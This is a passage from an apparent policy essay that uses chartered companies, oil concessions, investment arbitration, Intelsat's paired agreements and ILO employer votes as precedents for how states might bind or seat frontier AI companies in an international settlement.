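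| 1813 | The monopoly on trade with India, except in tea, and a declaration that the Crown was sovereign over the company's territory | The charter was about to expire, and merchants outside the company wanted to trade |
| 1858 | The government of India and the company's army | The Indian rebellion of 1857 |

In 1767, the British government had an early chance to settle who owned Bengal, when Lord Chatham argued that the East India Company's conquests legally belonged to the Crown. The government instead accepted the company's offer of £400,000 a year, which gave the Treasury an interest in the company's success. When the payments stopped a few years later, the prime minister, Lord North, again avoided the question of ownership because the company's monopoly was the main way of bringing Indian revenue to Britain.

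Many politicians also had a personal interest in the company. By the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its stock or were paid by it, Gautam Mukunda writes in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). The delay harmed the people of Bengal. The company raised taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

War also protected the company. In 1782 the Commons called for Hastings's removal. The directors agreed, but they changed their minds two months later because he was doing better in a war against the Marathas. Parliament passed the act of 1784 partly in response, but the company fought Mysore twice more before 1800. The House of Lords tried Hastings for seven years and acquitted him in 1795. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, argued that Parliament had never given anyone absolute power in India and never could.

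In 1813 Parliament took away a large part of the company's business without a bankruptcy or a revolt to prompt it. Parliament renewed the charter for twenty years at a time, so the company had to ask for renewal on a known date, and its competitors knew when to lobby. At the next renewal, in 1833, Parliament ended the company's trade and left it to administer India. It removed the company from government 93 years after the grant of Bengal's taxes, when the rebellion had made its rule indefensible.

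### Whose acts were they?

The Dutch state took over the possessions and debts of the bankrupt Dutch East India Company in the 1790s. More than a century later, it disputed ownership of Palmas, a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, with the United States. To support its claim, it had to show, and did show, that the company had acted as the state.

The United States claimed the island of Palmas as the successor of Spain, which had ceded the Philippines to it in 1898. The Netherlands relied on contracts that the Dutch East India Company had made with local princes from 1677 onwards. Both governments agreed to accept the decision of a single arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber. One preliminary question was whether a trading company's contracts could count at all. In the *Island of Palmas case* (1928), Huber held that the company's acts in acquiring and governing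 territory were, under international law, the acts of the Dutch state, because the state had given the company public powers for that purpose. The Netherlands won the island because it could show a long and peaceful exercise of authority there and Spain could not.

Huber held that the princes' contracts with the company were not treaties between equals, though they could serve as evidence of Dutch rule. The company could therefore use them to acquire rights for its government, but the princes could not rely on them as treaties.

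In 1624, James I and the States General found it convenient to treat the killings on Amboyna as the Dutch East India Company's doing. In the 1920s, the Dutch government wanted the company's old contracts to count as its own. Unless the law makes it choose, a state can disown a company's crimes and keep its conquests. Modern law comes closer to forcing that choice. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of any person or body that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity, even if they exceed their instructions.

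If a settlement authorised an American company to inspect other countries' data centres on the US government's behalf, other states could probably hold the United States responsible for what the inspectors did. That responsibility would not extend to a company that merely sold software to a foreign ministry. Many cases would fall between these two, such as a company whose models helped the armed forces choose targets, so states would do well to specify in the settlement when a company's acts count as a state's.

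### The International Association of the Congo

A private body once obtained international recognition even though no state had given it public powers. King Leopold II of Belgium wanted a colony but his government did not, so he worked through the International Association of the Congo, which he controlled behind a philanthropic image. Its agents, led by the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, collected hundreds of agreements in which Congolese chiefs supposedly gave up their land and authority.

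Leopold then sought recognition from one government at a time. The United States recognised the Association's flag as that of a friendly government in April 1884. Leopold promised free trade to other countries' merchants, and promised France the first chance to buy the territory if he ever sold it. Germany recognised the Association in November and Britain in December. Both preferred it to a stronger rival on the Congo.

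Meanwhile, the powers were meeting in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and colonisation in Africa. The Association had no seat at first, though Stanley attended with the American delegation. By the end of the conference, almost all the participants had recognised the Association. On 26 February 1885, the day the participants signed the Berlin General Act, the Association formally accepted the act and became bound by it. Within months, Leopold was ruling the territory as the Congo Free State.

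The General Act promised free trade in the Congo basin, forbade trading monopolies, and required the powers to protect the African population. From the early 1890s, Leopold's government claimed all "vacant" land and the rubber and ivory on it, which amounted to a monopoly. Its soldiers and the concession companies forced people to collect rubber by taking hostages, burning villages, and killing or mutilating those who resisted. Estimates of the deaths run into the millions, but they are uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

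The powers had few means of enforcing the promises. The act provided for an international commission to supervise navigation on the river, but the powers never set it up. Britain complained to the other signatories in 1903, after missionaries and campaigners had publicised the abuses, but they took no joint action. Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908, 23 years after a recognition process that had taken less than a year.

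The Association shows that states can give a private body international standing if enough of them choose to, which fits the International Court of Justice's later view that the subjects of law depend on the needs of the community. But the powers treated the Association as a government with a territory. An AI company is not a government and has no territory, so the case offers little precedent for recognising one as a company. It is more useful as a warning against granting recognition before promises are kept. Leopold was recognised first, and by the time he had to keep his promises, the other governments had nothing left to withhold from him.

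### AI companies as company-states

*Silicon Sovereigns* and several other works compare AI companies to the East India Company. Mukunda notes that the East India Company had an army of about 260,000 men, twice the size of Britain's. He concedes that AI companies have nothing like it, but he cites their defence contracts, the $29 million that AI billionaires spent on a single congressional primary in New York, and their executives' seats at the G7 summit. He fears that companies invited to such meetings today might one day decide who is invited.

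Frontier AI companies have no armies, but their lack of distance from authority matters more to the comparison. Directors in London waited about ten months for an answer from India, so they had to let their officials there decide. Anthropic complied with the US government's export order of June 2026 within hours. A frontier AI company also has no charter and no territory like Bengal. Its money comes from customers and investors in places where governments can tax, regulate or cut off its business.

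But officials can be near a company and still not understand it. A minister today may not know what a model in a nearby data centre can do, just as a minister in 1770 could not see what was happening in Calcutta. This gap in knowledge could widen if AI systems began to act faster than officials could review their actions. The company would then have some of the freedom that the sea voyage gave Hastings, although the government could still end it by cutting off the electricity.

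*The Invisible Charter*, a paper on AI and colonial infrastructure, compares frontier developers to the East India Company, which went from trading to governing. It argues that countries with no frontier company rely on foreign models they cannot inspect, copy or refuse, and that this reliance will give the developers power to set those countries' norms. The history of Bengal does not fit this argument well. By the late 1720s, the province supplied 70 per cent of the company's trade, so the company depended on Bengal at least as much as Bengal depended on it. The company's rule came from a military victory and the taxes that followed.

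Dependence on AI developers is a concern even without the comparison to chartered companies, since a developer or its home state can already cut off foreign customers. *The Invisible Charter* recommends fairer access to compute, compulsory disclosure of how models behave, and a guaranteed right to change suppliers. The right to change suppliers would help most directly, because a government that can leave has bargaining power.

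Dependence also partly explains why Parliament was slow to act. Parliament could have legislated against the company at any time, but the Treasury wanted the revenue and many politicians held the stock. A government that relied on one AI company for its defence, and whose voters had their pensions invested in it, could be in the same position without having granted a charter. The Pentagon, by contrast, had other suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic.

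AI companies would resemble the chartered companies much more closely if states gave one of them public powers, such as running the monitoring system for a training limit. Later companies that worked abroad, including the oil companies, usually received contractual rights without powers of government. States that wanted to grant more than that could copy the fixed term from the old charters and require the company to apply for renewal. In 1853, Parliament renewed the East India Company's powers without setting an end date, and it withdrew them only after the 1857 rebellion.

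## Contracts between companies and states, from oil to data centres

Oil companies working abroad in the twentieth century held concessions, contracts in which a state lets a company exploit a resource on agreed terms. A company with a concession makes promises in its own name without joining a treaty, which is the contract grade of seat. Most oil-producing countries ran their industries this way until the early 1970s, and few of the contracts lasted as long as intended.

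### What a concession contains

According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Oil Agreements in Iran*, a concession gave a company the exclusive right to look for oil in a defined area for a limited time. The company bore the risk of finding nothing. If it found oil, it could sell the oil freely and had to pay the government agreed sums. The two sides also had to choose someone to settle disputes, since neither trusted the other's courts.

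In 1901, the shah of Iran granted a sixty-year concession over most of the country to William Knox D'Arcy, an English financier. D'Arcy paid £20,000 in cash and £20,000 in shares, and promised 16 per cent of annual net profits. His partners struck oil in 1908 and formed the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later renamed Anglo-Iranian and now BP. In 1914 the British government bought 51 per cent of it to secure fuel for the navy.

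The company and Iran never agreed on what counted as profit. The company left out the earnings of its foreign subsidiaries and deducted the discount it gave the Royal Navy. In 1931 its profits fell by about 36 per cent and its payment to Iran by 76 per cent. Reza Shah cancelled the concession the next year. Britain complained to the League of Nations, whose mediator left the company and Iran to negotiate a new concession.

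The 1933 concession cut the company's area by about four-fifths but extended its rights to 1993. The company would pay four shillings for each ton of oil, plus a fifth of its dividends above a fixed amount. An Iranian delegate could attend board meetings about the company's relations with Iran. Under the closing articles, in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 82/34 II (F 94) APOC Concession*, an Arbitration Court would decide who was responsible for any breach and what should follow. Iran complained that the company had already refused arbitration once, in 1909, over an unpaid annual fee, according to a statement in the same file.

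### Nationalisation and the ruling of 1952

In 1947, the British government collected £16.8 million in tax from the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, while Iran received £7.1 million in royalties and taxes. By then, Venezuela was taking half the profits of the oil companies operating there. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company offered Iran better terms in 1949, but Iran's parliament never approved them, and in March 1951 it voted to nationalise the industry. Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign for nationalisation, became prime minister the following month.

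Britain sued Iran at the International Court of Justice, which could hear the case only with Iran's consent. Iran had accepted the Court's authority over disputes about treaties it joined after 1932. Britain therefore argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain, because the League had helped bring it about.

In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co* (1952), the International Court of Justice rejected by nine votes to five the argument that the company's agreement with Iran was also a treaty between Iran and Britain. The judges called the agreement "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain had not signed it, so neither state owed the other anything under it. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Levi Carneiro* acknowledges that the British government owned most of the company's shares, but the Court still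 did not treat the contract as a treaty.

The judges had not decided whether the nationalisation was lawful. The Mossadegh Project's *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Reiterates Threat* reproduces newspaper announcements in which the company insisted that its claim still stood. The company also took legal action against firms that bought Iranian oil. Iran's output fell from 664,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952, while the world's rose by about two million, although Mosaddegh's advisers had told him that the West could not manage without Iran. Nineteen American oil companies pooled supplies under the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic.

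In February 1953, Britain and the United States offered to let Iran manage its own oil industry if it paid compensation and sold oil through an international group of companies. Mosaddegh refused. In August, a coup that the US Central Intelligence Agency secretly assisted removed him from power.

### The consortium of 1954

Herbert Hoover Jr., the American envoy, concluded that the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company could not return to Iran alone without provoking nationalists again. He wanted the five largest American oil companies to join it. These companies already had plenty of oil in neighbouring countries, and the US Justice Department was suing them for running a worldwide cartel. According to The Mossadegh Project's *Divvying Up the Loot*, Hoover had accepted his post on condition that the Justice Department did not press the suit.

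*Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a US Senate subcommittee's report, describes the argument inside Washington. The State Department regarded the companies as instruments of foreign policy. Justice Department lawyers replied that the cartel's deals were "in effect private treaties" and that national security should rest on government decisions. President Truman had ended the criminal investigation in January 1953, leaving only a civil case. A year later, the American companies warned Hoover that pursuing even the civil case would harm the talks. The attorney general then advised that the consortium would not in itself break antitrust law.

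Governments also bargained over the shares. In February 1954, Under Secretary of State Walter Bedell Smith (1954) proposed 35 per cent for Anglo-Iranian, 30 for Shell and 35 for American companies, and asked Britain to settle the shares "at government level". Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden announced a final division of 40 per cent for Anglo-Iranian, 40 for American companies, 14 for Shell and 6 for a French company (Hansard, 1954).

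Iran's national oil company owned the fields, the consortium ran them, and the government received half the profits for at least 25 years. Iran paid Anglo-Iranian £25 million in compensation. The other companies paid Anglo-Iranian far more for their places in the consortium. They paid $90 million in the first year and then a fee on production until the fees totalled $510 million.

The consortium's contract was with Iran, but its membership reflected a bargain among the United States, Britain and France. The American companies also obtained something in return for joining. If states needed AI companies to carry out a settlement, the companies might likewise ask for relief from lawsuits or regulation.

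### Bargaining as a bloc: Tehran and Tripoli

In 1970, Libya's new military government demanded a higher posted price, the reference price on which companies paid tax, and cut the production of those that refused. Occidental Petroleum was the most exposed because it had no other oil for its European refineries. Its head, Armand Hammer, asked Exxon to sell him oil at cost, but Exxon would sell only at the normal price. Occidental gave in that September, and the larger companies followed within weeks. The Persian Gulf states soon obtained similar terms, so Libya asked for more. Petrini (2014) traces this sequence in *Public Interest, Private Profits*.

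In January 1971, the oil companies agreed to negotiate together and proposed a single five-year agreement with all the members of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries. Fifteen of them also promised to share oil with any company that Libya punished. Negotiating prices jointly risked breaking American antitrust law, so the Justice Department issued letters clearing the companies to do so. Irwin, the American envoy, told the Shah that the companies had received these assurances only on 15 January and had not had time to prepare a joint position (*Telegram From the Under Secretary of State (Irwin)*, 1971).

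The Shah and the Saudi oil minister refused to negotiate alongside Libya, but promised that the Gulf states would keep to a separate five-year deal even if Libya won better terms. The largest companies, which produced mostly in the Gulf, were inclined to accept, while smaller ones in Libya suspected a betrayal. OPEC had asked for an increase of 54 cents a barrel and the companies had offered 15, but they conceded almost 49 for Iran's main grade of oil. Two days before the Tehran agreement, their spokesman told Western diplomats that the companies had "collapsed", according to the State Department's *Oil Situation (Briefing by Companies)* (1971).

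Giving in cost the companies less than it might seem. The price of refined products in Europe rose by between 50 and 100 per cent after the Tehran agreement and the one with Libya that followed in Tripoli. As Petrini shows, the companies could accept higher taxes as long as they could pass them on, and the governments of most of their customers had not taken part in the negotiations.

The companies did better at keeping their promise to share oil. When Libya nationalised BP's operations later in 1971, the other companies pooled their supplies. Executives said this had allowed the American firm Bunker Hunt to "stand firm", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Libya nationalised Hunt's operations in 1973.

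The five-year terms lasted less than three years. The dollar lost value and inflation rose, so the two sides revised the prices in 1972 and again in 1973. In October 1973, ten days after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Gulf states raised the posted price by 70 per cent without the companies' agreement. By January it was almost four times its level before the war. The companies could not enforce the original terms, and their home governments did not enforce them either.

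Frontier AI companies that wanted to negotiate jointly over a settlement would face an antitrust problem. An agreement among competitors to train fewer or smaller models could look like an illegal cartel even if its purpose was safety. The companies would need clearance from the US government, and European regulators might also want to review the agreement.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon gave a general explanation for such reversals in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company invests, it can take its money elsewhere, so a host government that wants the investment offers generous terms. Once the company has drilled the wells and built the refinery, it cannot remove them, and the risk that made the terms seem fair has passed. The government can then demand more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

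Iran's income per barrel fits the pattern:

| Period | Arrangement | Iran's average income per barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 1913–1932 | D'Arcy concession | $0.12 |
| 1933–June 1951 | 1933 concession | $0.22 |
| 1955–1973 | Consortium | $1.05 |
| 1974–1978 | Companies as buyers | $10.11 |

The last two rows are calculated from Encyclopaedia Iranica's totals, and none of the figures are adjusted for inflation. The jump after 1973 came mainly from the price of oil. But Iran also gained control that year. It told the consortium that it would not extend the 1954 agreement beyond 1979, and the companies gave up running the fields in exchange for a privileged right to buy the oil.

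A company's sunk assets weaken its position against a host state only when the state can use them without the company. In 1951 Iran took over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's wells and its refinery at Abadan but still lost the dispute, because it lacked tankers and customers and other countries had oil to spare. By 1973 oil was scarce, and Iran had more staff of its own and more possible buyers.

That condition matters for AI. A host government that seized an oil field could pump the same oil for decades. A seized data centre and the model weights on it would lose their value much sooner, and the company's home state might refuse to license replacement chips. The host's ministries and hospitals might also have come to rely on the developer's products. The host could therefore become more dependent after the investment, the reverse of what Vernon described.

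Competition limits this reversal. A host that can download a good open model, or buy from a rival developer, can risk a dispute with the company that built its data centre. A settlement could also undo the reversal if states agreed to cap the training of new models. Existing models would then become outdated much more slowly, and a copy seized today might still be among the best in ten years. The cap would protect the public from dangerous models but make developers' weights more tempting to seize. Companies that understood this would want guarantees against seizure before they accepted a cap.

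### Data centres and model access since 2025

Governments and AI companies have begun to sign contracts and looser agreements with each other. Alais (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, calls this "governance by procurement". He argues that decisions about surveillance and war are now made in contracts that most of the people affected cannot contest. Hours after blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI that had apparently similar safeguards. Altman admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed". Alais proposes that states without AI companies work through technical standards bodies, though he concedes that standards bind only those who are required to follow them.

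The largest agreement with a foreign host is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI announced in May 2025. Under the published terms, the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI and the American company Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. The Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements.

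In this case the host's own company, G42, pays for the data centre, which cannot be moved. OpenAI supplies the models and can serve its customers from elsewhere, so G42 would suffer most if the partnership failed. The American government also has a more central role than Britain had in 1933, because the project depends on chips that it must license. The Emirates' investments in the United States give them some leverage in return, but those investments are under American jurisdiction.

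Other agreements contain weaker commitments. In July 2025, Britain and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding under which OpenAI would explore investing in British data centres, share technical information with the government's AI Security Institute and look for uses of its models in public services. The memorandum is not legally binding, so neither side could sue if the other did not follow through. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a three-year memorandum with Rwanda that gives public-sector developers access to Claude and covers work on health and education.

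In April 2025, Microsoft promised to write into its contracts with European governments that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. Such a clause would be a company's binding promise to a foreign state to resist its own home state, and it would give the customer a claim if Microsoft complied without going to court. But a court case can take months, and the export order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's customers the same evening.

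### How companies gained rights against states

After 1952, a company whose host state broke a contract could not rely on its home state to treat the contract as a treaty. Lawyers found other ways to protect such companies under international law.

One way to protect a company against later changes by the state was to write the protection into the contract. Texaco and Standard Oil of California held concessions in Libya that the government had promised not to change without their consent. The contracts referred partly to international law and provided for arbitration. Libya nationalised the companies' operations in 1973 and 1974 and refused to take part in the arbitration, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed the French jurist René-Jean Dupuy as sole arbitrator.

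In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the arbitrator, Dupuy, ruled that international law governed the contracts and that Libya had to restore the companies' rights. He held that a company could have limited capacity in international law, enough to enforce such a contract, without becoming the equal of a state. The contracts were still not treaties, so the award is compatible with the 1952 judgment. Libya never returned the fields, but it settled with the companies for $152 million worth of oil. In two similar cases against Libya, brought by BP and an American company, the arbitrators awarded only damages, so Dupuy's order to restore the concession is weak precedent.

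The ICSID Convention of 1965, which governments negotiated at the World Bank, set up a permanent centre where a company and a foreign state can arbitrate an investment dispute. Only states can join the Convention, and a state that joins must still consent separately in writing before a dispute goes to arbitration. It cannot then withdraw that consent on its own. While the arbitration continues, the company's home state may not pursue the claim itself. An ordinary dispute over a concession therefore need not become a quarrel between governments, as one did in 1951.

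States now consent in advance to arbitration with foreign investors in thousands of investment treaties. Two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to pay compensation for expropriation, and each lets the other's companies bring claims directly. A company can use these treaties without signing a contract with the host state or taking part in the negotiations. Most of the treaties place no obligations on the company, so the host usually cannot bring claims against it. In an AI settlement, states could correct this by licensing a developer only if it consented to arbitration with foreign governments that relied on its promises.

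### Capping or seizing an AI company

An investment treaty normally protects only foreign investors, so OpenAI could not use one against the United States. If Congress capped its training runs or nationalised it, the company would have to rely on American courts and the Constitution. Foreign shareholders covered by a treaty might have a claim, because tribunals have often let shareholders sue for losses on their investment. At Anthropic's listing price, a foreign investor with a tenth of the company would hold about $150 billion in shares. The largest award so far was about $50 billion, made in 2014 to the former owners of the Russian oil company Yukos, and Russia has refused to pay it.

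Suppose an American developer owned a data centre in South Korea and a settlement obliged Korea to close it. The free trade agreement between the two countries lets American investors take Korea to arbitration. If Korea took the building and the chips, it would owe their market value. If it only limited the size of training runs, it would have a good defence. In 2016, a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim that Uruguay's health warnings on cigarette packets had expropriated its brands, because states may regulate in good faith to protect public health. The developer's case would be stronger if Korea had promised in a contract not to change the rules.

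Investment treaties do not cover every pair of countries. The United States has one with Rwanda but none with Britain or the Emirates, so an American developer in either of the latter two would depend on its contracts or on a subsidiary in a third country. Tribunals are wary of companies that reorganise for this purpose once a dispute is foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and in 2015 a tribunal dismissed its claim as an abuse of rights.

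States negotiating a settlement could remove most of these claims in advance. In 2020, most members of the European Union agreed to end the investment treaties among themselves, including clauses that would have protected existing investors for years after the treaties ended. An AI settlement could similarly state that its limits on training do not breach any investment treaty between its members.

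Promises in existing contracts would be harder to deal with. A government could ask for an exception for future AI agreements before it signs a new contract. But by Vernon's reasoning, a country that is still competing for a data centre is in a weak position to insist on one.

The United States and Iran found another solution in 1981, when they ended the hostage crisis. Iran had taken over American businesses after its revolution, and hundreds of companies were suing it in American courts. The US government ended those lawsuits without the companies' consent and sent the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague, where companies with large claims could appear for themselves. Iran agreed to put part of its frozen money into a fund to pay the awards and to replenish the fund as needed. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, and the tribunal awarded American claimants more than $2 billion. States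 could likewise cancel AI companies' claims arising from a cap and compensate the companies from a common fund, which would cost money but would give no company a veto.

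## Treaties that companies sign or vote under

A treaty can also give companies a formal place in the organisation it creates. Companies were signatories to Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, and voted in it from 1964 until its privatisation in 2001. Employers have voted on the text of treaties at the International Labour Organization (ILO) since 1919.

### Intelsat's paired agreements

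Intelsat owned and ran satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. To set it up, governments signed a treaty, and each government then either signed a second agreement on money and operations or named a telecommunications body to sign it. The interim versions of both agreements date from August 1964 and are printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement Establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The permanent versions followed in 1971. Article II(b) of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) allowed governments to name a "public or private" body.

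Most governments named the state administration that ran their telephones, but the United States named the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which had private shareholders. The Philippines also named a company, the Philippine Communications Satellite Corporation. According to the *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964), the second agreement took effect for that company on 30 November 1966, the day the treaty took effect for the Philippines.

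The 1971 treaty distinguished "Parties", which were states, from "Signatories", which had signed the operating agreement. The Parties normally met every two years in an Assembly, where each had one vote and decisions of substance needed a two-thirds majority. They dealt with general policy, amendments to the treaty and relations with other states. The Signatories supplied the capital in proportion to their use of the satellites and earned a return on it. They also chose the Board of Governors, which ran the business and weighted its votes by investment. Article VI barred each body from interfering with the others' powers, so the Assembly could not take over the Board's commercial decisions.

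COMSAT therefore owed duties to the other Signatories in its own name, such as paying its share of the costs. Article II(b) left COMSAT's relations with the US government to American law. A company could remain a Signatory only as long as its government wanted it to. If a Signatory withdrew, its government had to take its place, name a successor or leave Intelsat as well.

Intelsat's design could also serve an AI settlement that placed duties on companies for years. The United States could sign a treaty and name OpenAI and Anthropic to sign an operating agreement on inspections and payments into a common fund. If Anthropic then refused to pay, the other signatories could bring a claim against it directly, and the US government would still have to cover the unpaid amount. Intelsat had only one Signatory for each country, so states would need a new rule for countries with several frontier companies.

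### Votes in proportion to use

Under the 1964 agreements, Signatories voted in an interim committee according to quotas based on estimates of telephone traffic. COMSAT cast the votes of the United States, which began with about 61 per cent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, puts the figure at 60.1. The estimates included long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. New members could receive at most 17 per cent in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could never fall below about 50.5 per cent.

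Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the members had not agreed within 60 days. COMSAT could then pass the decision with the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

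The Europeans had considered building a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The United States had to call a conference on permanent terms, and everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk by then. The conference opened in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect four years later. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT had both managed the system and cast the largest vote. The agreements ended its role as manager, after a transition period that lasted until 1979.

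COMSAT lost influence because the US government had agreed in 1964 to give up later control in exchange for speed and control over the early choices, above all the type of satellite. A frontier AI company that accepted a seat on interim terms would run the same risk, since its home state could give away part of the company's position in the next round of talks.

### Why Washington kept the negotiating

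Congress created COMSAT largely because the government did not want AT&T to run satellite communications. AT&T owned most of the American telephone system, handled almost all overseas calls from the United States, and traditionally negotiated with foreign governments itself. In the summer of 1960, it told the Federal Communications Commission that it planned a global satellite system. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Most international calls ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

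The Kennedy administration wanted to win those countries over in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. The armed forces wanted satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because simple and even portable ground stations can use them. Forethought writes that AT&T's network would probably have been the quickest route to an international service, but it would have been a different service. NASA and the State Department also thought the government should oversee talks on a matter of such geopolitical importance.

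Officials disagreed about who should own the new system. The State Department wanted public ownership, partly so that it could do the negotiating, and the Justice Department feared a monopoly. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation to be slow. Some senators filibustered the compromise bill for several weeks. A former State Department official told the COMSAT History Project that they stopped in return for hearings on the bill's foreign policy side, at which Secretary of State Dean Rusk would testify.

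The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 divided COMSAT's shares equally between telephone companies and the general public. Each group chose six of the fifteen directors, and the president appointed three. The act also required the president to supervise the company's relations with foreign governments and international bodies. Under section 402, COMSAT had to tell the State Department whenever it entered business negotiations abroad, and the department would advise it on foreign policy. Section 403 let the attorney general ask a court to stop the company from acting against the law's purposes.

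Early in 1964, two COMSAT executives and officials of the State and Defense Departments visited London, Paris, Bonn and Rome, where they showed their hosts a draft of the interim agreement. The *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* describes the trip. It was preparation for a conference in Rome that February, the first major meeting with the European group in which the United States officially took part. The U.S. State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* allowed the delegates to explore other countries' views but not to negotiate.

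AT&T is a closer parallel to OpenAI or Anthropic than COMSAT, which Congress created solely for this purpose. AT&T already had the research, the customers and the foreign contacts when the government took an interest. It received a large minority stake in COMSAT, and no telephone company could vote for more than three directors. In 1969, Congress tied the telephone companies' board seats to their combined shareholding, leaving them with no seats if they held less than 8 per cent. AT&T, the strongest private developer, thus got a share of the profits and some influence over COMSAT, the company that signed, but did not sign itself.

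### What became of COMSAT's seat

Intelsat began to lose its near-monopoly in the 1970s. In 1984, President Ronald Reagan allowed other American companies to compete with it, even though COMSAT, an American company, was its largest shareholder. By then COMSAT was also the American signatory of Inmarsat, a satellite organisation for shipping with the same two-level structure. The Soviet signatory was a state enterprise, which suggests that the design can accommodate rival powers with very different economies. COMSAT later expanded into hotel video and sport.

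In 1999, a U.S. Senate committee reported on a bill to repeal the rules that Congress had written for COMSAT. It argued that the rules burdened one company with unique restrictions, for example on its access to capital. That year, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin bought 49 per cent of COMSAT, which was the United States' signatory in Intelsat. It bought the rest in August 2000, after Congress had removed the limits on ownership.

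The seat ended less than a year later, in July 2001, when Intelsat became an ordinary company and the Signatories exchanged their investments for shares in it. The states kept a small organisation of their own to hold the new company to its promises of worldwide service. Lockheed Martin held about a quarter of Intelsat's shares until private equity firms bought the company in 2005. The notes to the U.S. Code show that the president's duty to supervise COMSAT's foreign relations lapsed in April of that year.

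A settlement that named an AI company as a signatory would need to specify what happens if someone buys the company. A merger could transfer Anthropic's duties, and any vote it had, to an owner that no government had chosen. The simplest protection would be to end the company's seat when control changed, unless its home state named it again and the other states agreed.

### Employers' votes at the International Labour Organization

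Governments founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919 as part of the peace settlement after the First World War. Its members meet every year to adopt conventions, which are treaties on working conditions that each state can choose to ratify. Every state sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker. Each delegate votes individually, so an American employer can vote with a French employer and against the American government. The government chooses the employer and the worker in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. If it sends only the employer or only the worker, that delegate may speak but not vote.

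An International Labour Organization convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass. If every delegate votes, governments have half the votes, and employers and workers have a quarter each. Employers cannot block a convention alone, but they can if slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates join them. If employers and workers all support a convention, they still need a third of the government delegates to pass it.

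These votes help governments learn early whether the people who must apply a rule will accept it. In 1999, the conference unanimously adopted a convention against the worst forms of child labour. By August 2020, it had become the first ILO convention ratified by all 187 members. The 1996 convention on home work, such as sewing garments at home for a factory, passed with most employers abstaining, and fewer than twenty countries have ratified it. The employers' votes may not explain the difference, because few governments would defend the practices the 1999 convention bans, such as child prostitution, while rules on home work cost businesses money in many countries.

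Employers and workers can also raise breaches that governments would prefer to ignore. In 1996, a group of workers' delegates complained about forced labour in Myanmar, which had ratified the convention against it. An inquiry confirmed the abuses, but Myanmar did not carry out its recommendations. In 2000, the ILO responded by using its power to recommend action against a member for the first time. If companies had a similar right in an AI settlement, an American developer that suspected a hidden training run in China could demand an inquiry even if the US government wanted to avoid a dispute.

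The votes take time and sometimes produce nothing. In 1998, the conference gave up on a planned convention on contract labour, which the employers had opposed. In 2012, the employers' group disputed the view of the ILO's legal experts that the convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike. The committee that reviews the worst breaches could not agree on which cases to discuss and, for the first time since its creation in the 1920s, examined none. The dispute continued until the ILO's governing body voted in November 2023 to put the question to the International Court of Justice.

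After the conference approves a convention, a government only has to submit it to its legislature or other competent authority, and is not bound unless it ratifies. The first convention, adopted in 1919, limited industrial work to eight hours a day, but the United States, Britain and Germany never ratified it. The United States has ratified 14 of more than 190 conventions. An employer who votes for a convention takes on no obligations, whereas COMSAT could vote in Intelsat only because it had signed and invested. In an AI settlement, giving companies votes without obligations would be worse for the states than Intelsat's arrangement, because companies could shape the rules without committing to follow them.

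Separate votes also assume that employers are independent of their government. After the Soviet Union rejoined the International Labour Organization in 1954, Western employers objected that it sent managers of state enterprises as its employers. The United States gave notice in 1975 that it would leave, complaining, among other things, that this independence was eroding. It left in 1977 and returned in 1980. Giving DeepSeek a vote alongside China's two government votes would raise the same complaint. Most countries would also have no frontier company to send, and it is unclear whom a developer's delegate would represent.

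### An Intelsat for AI

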